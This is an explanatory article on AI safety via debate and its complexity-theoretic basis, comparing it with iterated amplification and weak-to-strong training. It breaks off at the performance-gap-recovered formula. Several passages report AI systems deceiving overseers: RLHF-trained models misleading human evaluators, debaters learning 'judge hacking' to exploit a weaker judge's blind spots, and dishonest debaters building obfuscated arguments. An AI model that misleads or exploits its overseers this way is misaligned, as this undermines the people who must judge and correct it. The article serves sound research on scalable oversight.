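# Can a weak judge oversee arbitrarily stronger AI debaters? The complexity-theoretic case for AI safety via debate

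## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI safety via debate is one of several proposed approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winning system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They used ideas from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to argue that the judge could be far weaker than the debaters.

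### Where human judgement runs out

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The model learns to produce what raters approve of, and their approval matches correctness only as far as they can tell a good output from a bad one.

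People often cannot reliably evaluate the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how well people evaluated a model's outputs before and after this training. On question answering, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the training reward was specific to the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general-purpose reward. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People approved of the outputs more after training, though the outputs were not necessarily more correct. A model trained on the intended reward, which the flawed signal only approximated, misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was the cause.

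Human oversight gets harder as the work gets longer and more intricate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. People, and in the worst case a court, have to judge what the text means, and a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Someone therefore has to be sure of every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract closely for each training example is far too expensive. OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), adds the examples of a computer security agent and an agent that coordinates a large fleet of industrial robots.

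Irving and his co-authors order such tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. People can label a photograph themselves, so a model can learn by imitating them. They cannot demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly built robot, but they can see whether the robot landed one, so a model can learn from their judgments. On harder tasks, people cannot judge the answer even with an explanation, because its flaws are too subtle. One could train a system to point out flaws, but a claimed flaw may itself be hard to judge and may have flaws of its own, and so on. Continuing this series leads to debate, in which two systems keep answering each other until a person has enough information to decide.

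### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, whom the literature usually calls Alice and Bob, and one judge.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its chance of winning.

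The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns the sides, so no debater has to defend a falsehood, although experimenters often make one debater lie to test whether honesty wins. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, which keeps the exchange short. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered.

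The purpose of the debates is to produce a training signal. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised every criticism worth raising, which a system learns to do through long training. A model can debate a copy of itself, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs, and another model can learn to imitate the human verdicts so that people don't have to read every debate. In the 2018 design, the trained system can state its answer without debating.

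The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides at each step, and the debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice had responded to "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice, and she should lose.

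The full argument for preferring one destination over another is a large tree of points, counterpoints and replies. A debate follows a single path through that tree. Because each debater picks the branch that most weakens the other's case, the outcome of one path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good but can count the score after a second champion has played the game out against it.

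All of this depends on what "AI safety via debate" labels its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, the paper expresses three further hopes. The first is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play comes close to such an equilibrium. The third is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures, so developers would lose little capability by using debate.

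Whether the central claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. Human judges bring prior beliefs and biases to a debate, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term judge hacking for when an advanced system exploits these weaknesses. Recent training results give some reason for worry. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker AI model judged stronger ones. Debaters appeared to find it considerably harder to learn to convince the judge of a true solution after the opponent had given a flawed derivation than to learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The paper describes judge hacking as the expected default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. This result concerns what current models learn first, with an AI judge in the human's place,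 so it leaves open whether honesty wins between players of the highest skill, which is the case the 2018 theorem addresses.

### Terms from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For example, finding duplicates on a guest list by comparing every pair of names takes polynomial time, and a list ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Trying every possible subset of the guests takes exponential time, because each additional name doubles the work, so it is infeasible for a list of a few hundred names.

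*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as whether a guest list is in alphabetical order. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a partly filled Sudoku grid, of any size, can be completed. A completed grid is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to complete large ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes the contrast as "easy to find" versus "easy to check". Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

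*PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. For example, a program can work out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns by exploring one line of play at a time, noting who wins, and reusing the same memory for the next line. The memory it needs stays small, though the running time can become enormous. PSPACE contains P and NP, and theorists believe it is much larger than either.

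To connect debate to AI training, Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and ask which problems a system with unlimited computing power could learn to solve from it. If $H$ answers questions itself and the system copies the answers, as in supervised learning, the system can learn to solve the problems in P. If the system proposes solutions and $H$ checks them, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the class grows to NP. In a debate where Alice makes a statement $x$ and Bob gives a reply $y$, Alice can win on a question $q$ exactly when $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ is true, meaning that she has a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches all of PSPACE.

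A good debate protocol has *completeness*, meaning that an honest debater defending a correct answer wins, and *soundness*, meaning that a debater defending a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify these guarantees with two numbers, $c > \tfrac12 > s$. If the right answer is "yes", the honest debater arguing for it must persuade the judge with probability at least $c$. If the right answer is "no", a debater arguing "yes" against an honest opponent may persuade the judge with probability at most $s$. Both conditions must hold whatever the honest debater's opponent does, even if that opponent has unlimited computation. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes $c$ and $s$ further apart.

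The remaining idea is the *oracle*. Complexity theorists normally assume that a program can specify what counts as a correct answer, but nobody can write such a program for human judgement. Brown-Cohen et al. therefore model the human as an oracle, a black box that answers one small question at a time without revealing how it reached the answer. A cook who asks a friend whether the soup is too salty is using the friend as an oracle, because the cook gets a yes or a no and learns nothing about how the friend's palate works. The model also allows the oracle's answers to be random, just as the friend might answer differently tomorrow.

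A 1992 theorem showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the theorem fails if the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. Having two provers compete makes efficient checking possible again, which is a good reason to use two debaters instead of one.

### "Exponentially smarter than the judge"

The 2018 theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. "AI safety via debate" describes the result as "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". A judge limited to polynomially many steps could settle questions that, as far as anyone knows, take exponentially many steps to answer directly. The proof turns the debate into the kind of alternating formula shown above.

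The theorem limits which questions debate can decide, but not how strong the debaters may be. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) restates the result as an equality, in which debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Debater power beyond what those problems require adds nothing that a judge could verify in this way. The word "exponentially" also depends on the unproved belief that P and PSPACE are different classes. If they are the same, the judge could in principle do the work alone in polynomial time.

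Irving and colleagues write that their complexity arguments are "analogies only" and that they "do not expect tractable machine learning algorithms to achieve all of PSPACE". They conclude only that, in principle, the strength of the models and the developers' ability to train them would limit what a supervised system can do, and the weakness of the supervisor would not. They also acknowledge that their theoretical model assumes limited judges who never make errors and debaters with unlimited computation. OpenAI's account adds that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or correct statements.

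### Three gaps

In this literature, "capability gap" can refer to three different quantities. Each theorem, protocol and experiment below tests the 2018 claim against one or more of them, and a result can allow a large gap in one but only a small gap in another.

**The gap between debaters and judge** is how much more the debaters can compute or know than the judge. The 2018 theorem places no limit on this gap. Experimenters have often studied differences in knowledge rather than computing power, because they can easily create them by showing the debaters a document or picture that the judge can't see. Experiments so far have found only a finite tolerance for the gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison across four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed difference in Elo rating, a score of playing strength computed from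 wins and losses. Every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

**The gap between the two debaters** is how much more the dishonest debater can compute than the honest one. Irving and colleagues assume the two are roughly matched, because if one debater, Alice, is too strong, she "may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot ...". Even in self-play, where both debaters are the same model, they can face unequal jobs. In the 2018 setting the honest debater may have to simulate an exponentially long computation, which no real system can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to remove that burden with protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. A dishonest debater of ordinary strength can also build an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can efficiently locate. According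 to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent can then do no better than guess at random. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a more recent protocol lets the honest debater win with resources comparable to its opponent's, provided that the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only a little.

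**The gap in length** is the difference between how long an argument is when spelled out in steps a human could check and how much the debaters can write out. It does not affect unlimited debaters, who can survey the whole tree of arguments and show the judge one path, but for real systems it can be decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name it as a key limitation of their results, which require the models to be able to produce reasoning, possibly very long, that careful human analysis could have verified. Barnes gives an example of knowledge that does not come in this form. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data, and the only way to support the rule in a debate might be to go through all of that data again.

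*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places the judge needs to inspect in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Doubling the question therefore adds only a fixed number of places. This reduces only the judge's work, because the honest debater still has to know which path through the argument leads to the flaw.

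## How a weak judge can settle a contest between unlimited debaters

Irving and colleagues reach their theorem by adding turns to the debate one at a time and working out which questions the judge can settle at each length. At every length, the judge remains a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

### Adding turns

Debate covers P with no turns and NP with one turn, in which Alice shows a solution for $H$ to check. However clever Alice is, nothing she shows will pass the check if no valid solution exists.

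One turn is not enough when the answer depends on something not existing. Suppose the question is whether the shortest tour of fifty cities uses the road from Lyon to Geneva. Alice can show a short tour that uses the road, and $H$ can add up its length, but $H$ can't tell whether a shorter tour exists. If Bob can reply, he does that search, and $H$ does very little work. Alice names a tour $x$, Bob names a tour $y$, and $H$ compares their lengths. If a shorter tour exists, Bob names it and wins, so Alice can win exactly when $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$. Questions of this form make up $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$, the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there exists" and "for all".

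| Turns | Alice can win on $q$ exactly when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P |
| 1 | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
| a fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1})$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ |
| polynomial in the length of $q$ | the same formula, with $n$ growing | PSPACE |

The theorem concerns the last row, and its proof is two sentences long in the original paper. It starts from a textbook result: for any problem $L$ in PSPACE, one can find a polynomial-time judge $H$ and a polynomial number of turns $n$ such that

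$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1,$$

where $q \in L$ means that the right answer to $q$ is "yes". Now let Alice choose the values that follow "there exists" and Bob the values that follow "for all". If the formula is true, Alice has an opening $x_0$ that keeps the rest of it true whatever Bob says. After his reply she again has a statement that keeps it true, and so on to the end, where $H$ outputs 1. If the formula is false, every opening by Alice leaves Bob a reply that keeps the rest false, and he can steer the debate to 0. In both cases the winner under optimal play gives the right answer.

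The mathematics is much older than the safety proposal. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the case of polynomially many turns to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976 and to their 1981 paper with Kozen, and the case of a fixed number of turns to Stockmeyer and Wrathall. Theorists used such "debate systems" to work out how hard problems are, especially two-player games. Irving and colleagues kept the mathematics but replaced the verifier with a person and the debaters with trained models.

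### One line of play for the whole tree

A judge who sees one debate can learn something about the debates that didn't happen, as a small example shows. Alice picks a bit, Bob picks a bit, and Alice picks another. The judge accepts if at least one of the first two bits is 1 and the last two bits differ. Of the eight possible debates, the judge accepts only 010, 101 and 110. Alice can still force a win by opening with 1 and then picking the opposite of Bob's bit. If she plays this way, the judge sees a single debate, such as 101, and applies the rule once to learn that Alice can force a win, which depends on all eight possible debates.

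That one debate is evidence about the other seven because Bob picked the second bit to find a place where Alice's opening fails. If his other option had beaten her, he would have taken it. If Alice had been careless, the same exchange might have ended in 100, and the judge would have reached the wrong answer despite applying the rule correctly.

The saving grows quickly with length. Twenty turns of one bit each allow 1,048,576 debates, and the judge still reads only one of them.

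Other arguments seem long because they consist of many steps, each depending on the one before. Irving and colleagues answer that debaters can rearrange such an argument into a shallow tree. One debater states what the first half of the argument establishes, the other chooses which half to examine, and they then split that half in the same way.

### Counting primes by halving

Their worked example is counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but Alice claims 173. To check her claim directly, the judge would have to test every number in the range. Instead, Alice must say how many of her 173 primes lie below 512, which also fixes her claim for the upper half. Because her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too. The true counts are 97 and 75, so if Alice gives 97 for the lower half, she is left claiming 76 for the upper half. Bob says the upper count is false,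 and Alice has to split that half in turn.

The table follows one such debate to the end, with the true counts in brackets.

| Halving | Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Lower half | Upper half | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1023 | 173 (172) | 97 (97) | 76 (75) | upper |
| 2 | 512–1023 | 76 (75) | 38 (38) | 38 (37) | upper |
| 3 | 768–1023 | 38 (37) | 19 (19) | 19 (18) | upper |
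| 4 | 896–1023 | 19 (18) | 8 (8) | 11 (10) | upper |
| 5 | 960–1023 | 11 (10) | 5 (5) | 6 (5) | upper |
| 6 | 992–1023 | 6 (5) | 2 (1) | 4 (4) | lower |
| 7 | 992–1007 | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (0) | upper |
| 8 | 1000–1007 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | lower |
| 9 | 1000–1003 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | lower |
| 10 | 1000–1001 | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (0) | upper |

After ten halvings, Alice's claim about 1,024 numbers has narrowed to the claim that 1,001 is prime. The judge has checked ten sums by this point and needs to test only this one number. It equals 7 × 11 × 13, so Alice loses.

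If Alice had hidden the error somewhere else, Bob would have followed it there. If she had given two errors that partly cancel, such as 99 below 512 and 74 above, both counts would have been false and Bob could have attacked either. But if she had said 172 at the start, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and whichever halves Bob chose, he would have ended at a number she was right about. Her best opening is therefore the true count.

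A debate over how many primes lie below $2^n$ takes $n$ halvings. The best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. For numbers of up to 200 bits, counting alone would take about $10^{30}$ steps, while the judge of a debate would check 200 sums and run one primality test.

Bob has to know which half is wrong at each split. In the table he knows the true count on every row, which the judge can't give him. If he knew only that 173 was too high and tossed a coin at each split, he would reach 1,001 in one debate out of 1,024 on average. In the others he would end at a number Alice had told the truth about, and he would lose. Bob can count through 1,024 numbers, but with 200-bit numbers he needs the unlimited power that the theorem assumes. A real debater without that power may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the error.

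The textbook result also uses halving to build its alternating formula for any problem in PSPACE. A machine with $s$ bits of memory has at most $2^s$ different memory states. If it stops, it never repeats a state, so it stops within $2^s$ steps. Alice claims that it ends by answering "yes" and states what its memory holds halfway through. Bob names the half that contains an error. After $s$ such rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With 300 bits of memory, the computation may run for more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, while Alice's statements add up to about 90,000 bits, or eleven kilobytes. Irving and colleagues note that the protocol works only if the simulated process is deterministic.

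### Why two debaters, when one prover suffices

A second model seems unnecessary, because interactive proofs (IP) with a single untrusted prover already cover all of PSPACE. Shamir proved this theorem, IP = PSPACE, in 1990 and published the journal version in 1992, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Drucker describes an interactive proof as a debate in which the second player makes completely random statements, so random questions can take the place of an intelligent opponent.

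The verifier first turns the logical formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $x \times y$, and "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$. The verifier can then evaluate the formula at any number modulo some large prime $p$, not only at 0 and 1. The prover makes claims about such polynomials, and the verifier tests each claim at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a false claim passes a test with probability at most $d/p$. If $d$ is 10 and $p$ is about a billion, that probability is at most about one in a hundred million.

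The method fails when part of the computation is a black box. Suppose one step is the question "Would a careful reader find this clause misleading?", with the clause written as a string of bits. A person can answer this for any actual clause. But the protocol eventually needs the answer for a "clause" whose first bit is 5,812 and whose second is 77. No such clause exists, so no person can answer, and the verifier can't carry out the test.

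Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false once computations may consult a black box. The PCP theorem, which concerns probabilistically checkable proofs, implies that anyone can encode a solution to an NP problem so that a verifier can meaningfully check it by reading three randomly chosen bits. Its proof also needs the computation to be open to inspection.

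The debate theorem still holds when $H$ consults a person, because its proof does not depend on how $H$ works. The alternating formula then includes those consultations, and Alice and Bob can work through it as before. In complexity theory, a result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) proved that debate equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, provided that the judge may read the whole debate. By contrast, relative to an oracle that gives random answers, interactive proofs with a single prover almost surely cannot decide every problem in PSPACE.

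Competition between provers does not guarantee this property by itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a 1997 protocol by Feige and Kilian in which two unlimited provers compete. It needs fewer rounds than standard interactive proofs, but it achieves this with algebraic methods that do not relativise.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still models human judgement this way, as a function that maps each question to yes or no. The debaters and the judge can only query it.

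Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that safety applications do not always need a second debater. They object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to count on either condition. They construct single-prover protocols that work with an oracle in two special cases.

The first case is a *robust* computation, meaning one whose output stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check just a sample of the answers. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so if the computation tolerates one wrong answer in a hundred, the verifier needs human answers to on the order of a hundred questions, however many the full computation would ask. That version protects only against provers with polynomial computing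 power. Other versions hold against unlimited provers but need more rounds and more work from the verifier. In the second case, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, so the algebraic method works again and the verifier needs only one query. A database can take this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority answer can create it. This is plausible for a question like whether most studies on a topic are sound. It does not cover their own motivating example, a long legal contract, if one bad passage is enough to spoil the contract. If five people judge each of 10,000 passages, three wrong answers about the same passage can change the verdict, even if the other 49,997 answers are right. For computations that depend on every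 answer, Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can be efficient in general, because the verifier would have to check every call to the oracle. The second debater is useful in these cases because Bob can point to the one call that went wrong.

### Cross-examination

In an ordinary debate, Alice can adapt each statement to everything said so far. Suppose a network has $2^{100}$ radio masts, and a short program computes which pairs interfere. Alice claims that with three frequencies, no two interfering masts need to share one. A full assignment would be far too long to write down. If Bob challenges her on two interfering masts, she can make up two different frequencies on the spot, without following any fixed assignment. She can therefore win even if no valid assignment exists.

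*Cross-examination* removes that freedom. Bob may question separate copies of Alice that cannot communicate and have not seen the debate. He asks one copy for the first mast's frequency and another for the second's. Neither copy knows which pair Bob has in mind, so Alice must have a rule, fixed in advance, that gives every mast a frequency. If three frequencies are too few, any such rule gives the same frequency to two interfering masts somewhere. Bob shows the judge that pair, and the judge checks that the masts interfere and that the two answers match. If three frequencies are enough, Alice's copies answer from a valid assignment, and Bob has no such pair to show.

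According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020, which extended the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The mast question is of this kind. Cross-examination is easy to set up with language models, because one can ask the same model the question with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context.

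The extension is harder for the debaters, though the judge still makes only one comparison. Bob now has to find one clash among more than $10^{30}$ masts, and Alice, if she is right, has to keep an equally large assignment consistently in mind.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge limited to polynomial time may still have to read a great deal. *Debate is efficient with your time* measures this reading by a problem's *debate query complexity*, the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to get the right answer in the worst case. This number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In the proof, the debaters argue about the judge's own computation.

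1. Alice and Bob hold the debate as usual.
2. Alice writes out the judge's whole computation on that debate, as a circuit of simple logic gates with one bit of output for each gate.
3. Bob either accepts this record or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs.
4. The judge reads which gate Bob named, reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that single gate.

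The paper uses the word "cross-examination" for this too, although no copies of Alice take part. She commits herself by writing the whole record before Bob chooses where to look.

For a circuit with $m$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, with $\log_2 m$ for the location and three for the values. A circuit of a million gates needs about 23 bits. The paper gives around 20 for a million-bit question, which fits a circuit not much larger than the question. If the circuit grew with the cube of the question's length, the bound for the same question would still be only about 63 bits.

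No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions over all possible debates. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, as it does when the question is whether a string contains an even number of ones, the judge must read more than $\log_2 n$ bits. A judge who uses randomness to choose which bits to read can save at most about three bits.

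This is compatible with an older theorem, which doesn't count the bits of the question that the judge reads. Drucker reports that Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in the 1990s that, for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who makes random checks needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. Their result relies on the PCP theorem, so it fails when the judge has to consult a black box.

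Black boxes also limit the logarithmic result. Russell and Sundaram proved that, with a random oracle, a judge who reads at most any fixed polynomial number of bits from the debate cannot decide every problem in PSPACE. Roughly, the question for the oracle may be longer than that limit, and the judge cannot ask a question without reading it. A human judge must therefore read at least the whole of the last disputed question, and if that question includes a contract clause, it will be much longer than 23 bits.

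*Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how queries about human values change the budget. Its proofs assume unlimited debaters, so it also leaves open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when debaters have limited computing power. A third open question concerns opaque judges. The second step of the protocol requires the debaters to exploit the judge's structure, which they can't do if the judge is a language model. They can't do it with a person either, because Alice can't write out the gates of somebody's judgement. Nobody has yet shown that debates between actual language models scale in this way.

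### What the theorem takes for granted

The 2018 theorem rests on several assumptions, and each does identifiable work in the proof.

- A polynomial-time judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, but it may be a different judge each time. In practice the human judge comes first, and somebody has to put the question in a form that this person can settle at the last step.
- The last step must be something the judge can actually check. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever reveals: it is useless to debate whether it landed heads or tails.
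- Both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob uses it to see which half of Alice's count is false, and an honest Alice uses it to give the true count for every range he names.
- Both debaters play optimally. In the three-bit debate, one careless choice by Alice turned a true answer into a false verdict, and the theorem gives no guarantee for play that is merely good.
- The judge never errs. The whole verdict can hang on whether 1,001 is prime, so a single mistake there reverses it, and an opponent who knows which mistakes the judge makes can steer the debate towards them.

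## What amplification and weak-to-strong training promise about the gap

Two other proposals aim to let people supervise systems stronger than themselves. In *iterated amplification*, a human works with several copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the team. In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that it generalises beyond the supervisor's errors. Amplification needs a small gap between the overseer and the overseen system only within each round of training, and its overall limit is at least as high as debate's. The gap that weak-to-strong training can tolerate has to be found by experiment, and it differs from task to task. The common claim that debate tolerates any gap while the other two need a small one is therefore too simple.

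### Amplification, round by round

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person can still divide the task by asking one assistant to estimate construction costs and another to look for passengers each design would serve badly, and then weigh the answers. If the assistants are copies of the model $X$ in training, the person and the copies form a composite system, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, where $H$ is the human.

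1. $H$ receives a question and puts a series of subquestions to copies of $X$.
2. $H$ combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
3. The developers train $X$ to give that answer directly, without any help. Researchers often call this step distillation.
4. The improved $X$ takes the place of the old copies, and the process repeats.

At first $X$ answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that $H$ can answer alone. $H$ can then delegate those questions to $X$ and attempt slightly harder ones. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and this model produces the training data.

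In one of the paper's experiments, the task is to find where an item ends up after a fixed way of shuffling 64 items is repeated a given number of times. For 13 shuffles, $H$ asks $X$ where the item is after six, asks where an item at that position would be after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. $H$ can work out two or three shuffles without $X$. Once $X$ has learned those, $H$ and $X$ together can handle up to 7, then 15, 31 and 63. Each step roughly doubles the number of shuffles, much as each halving in the prime-counting debate doubles the range the judge can cover.

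$X$ learned this task and four similar ones almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a short program played the human's part, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

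At any point in training, the composite system that oversees $X$ is only "modestly smarter" than $X$. The method needs $H$ and several copies of $X$ to do better than one copy, and a 10% improvement would be enough. The gap between the trained model and the unaided human has no such limit. If $H$ asks ten subquestions, and each leads to ten more, twenty levels amount to about $10^{20}$ consultations. If all goes well, the final model approximates the result of all those consultations in a single answer.

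Mistakes can also build up. In the shuffling task, the team was slightly less accurate at each new level than $X$ was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers. If $X$ is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a team that depends on two subanswers is right about 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano have argued that obfuscated arguments limit amplification as well as debate.

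### How far amplification reaches in the limit

Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they connect the two through equivalent definitions of PSPACE. Debate reaches PSPACE as the class of problems that reduce to adversarial games of polynomial length, while amplification reaches it as the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve.

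The three-bit game from the previous section, in which the judge accepts only 010, 101 and 110, shows the connection. To find out whether Alice can force a win, $H$ asks one copy of $X$ whether she can win after opening with 0 and another whether she can win after opening with 1, and answers "yes" if either copy does. Because Bob moves next, the copy that considers the opening 1 asks whether Alice can win after 10 and whether she can win after 11, and answers "yes" only if she can win after both. At the last level, $H$ applies the judge's rule to a finished string. A game with $n$ one-bit turns needs $n$ levels of questions, so a polynomial number of levels covers the games that debate can settle.

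Hubinger (2020) compared amplification and debate with other approaches in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, concerns the limit of amplification, called HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), in which a human consults copies of herself, who consult further copies. In weak HCH, they exchange only ordinary messages of manageable length. Hubinger had previously shown that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, and the follow-up shows that it reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

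The extra power comes from asking about one small part of a huge computation at a time. Suppose $H$ wants to know what a computer's memory holds at position $i$ after step $t$. The answer depends only on that position and its neighbours one step earlier, so $H$ asks the copies about those, and the copies ask about the step before. The questions stay short even when the memory is exponentially large, because a position or step number as large as $2^n$ has only about $n$ binary digits.

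But these chains of questions can be exponentially long. If each round of training adds one level, polynomially many rounds can solve only problems in PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory could search the whole tree one branch at a time. The result for EXP therefore describes a model that has finished a very long training process. Like the debate theorem, it assumes that training finds the optimum.

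On these results, amplification is at least as strong in the limit as basic debate. Cross-examination raises debate to NEXP, which contains EXP, so the ranking depends on which versions one compares.

Debate has an advantage over amplification, though, when there are few levels. If $H$ can compare only two holiday destinations at a time, amplification needs about ten levels to find the best of a thousand. A debate needs two turns, as in the shortest-tour example. Irving and colleagues attribute this advantage to who chooses the questions. In amplification, a model trained on human examples asks the subquestions, and a flaw may be too well hidden for any human to think of asking about it. In debate, an opponent as strong as the first debater looks for the flaw. The advantage disappears if developers train the questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

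### Weak-to-strong training and the measure of success

Amplification and debate try to improve supervision, while weak-to-strong training accepts poor supervision and relies on what the model learned beforehand. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned to recognise whether code does what a user asked. The supervisor then only has to draw out this ability, and imperfect labels might be enough to do that.

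Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes these as the usual steps in later work too. The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

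$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

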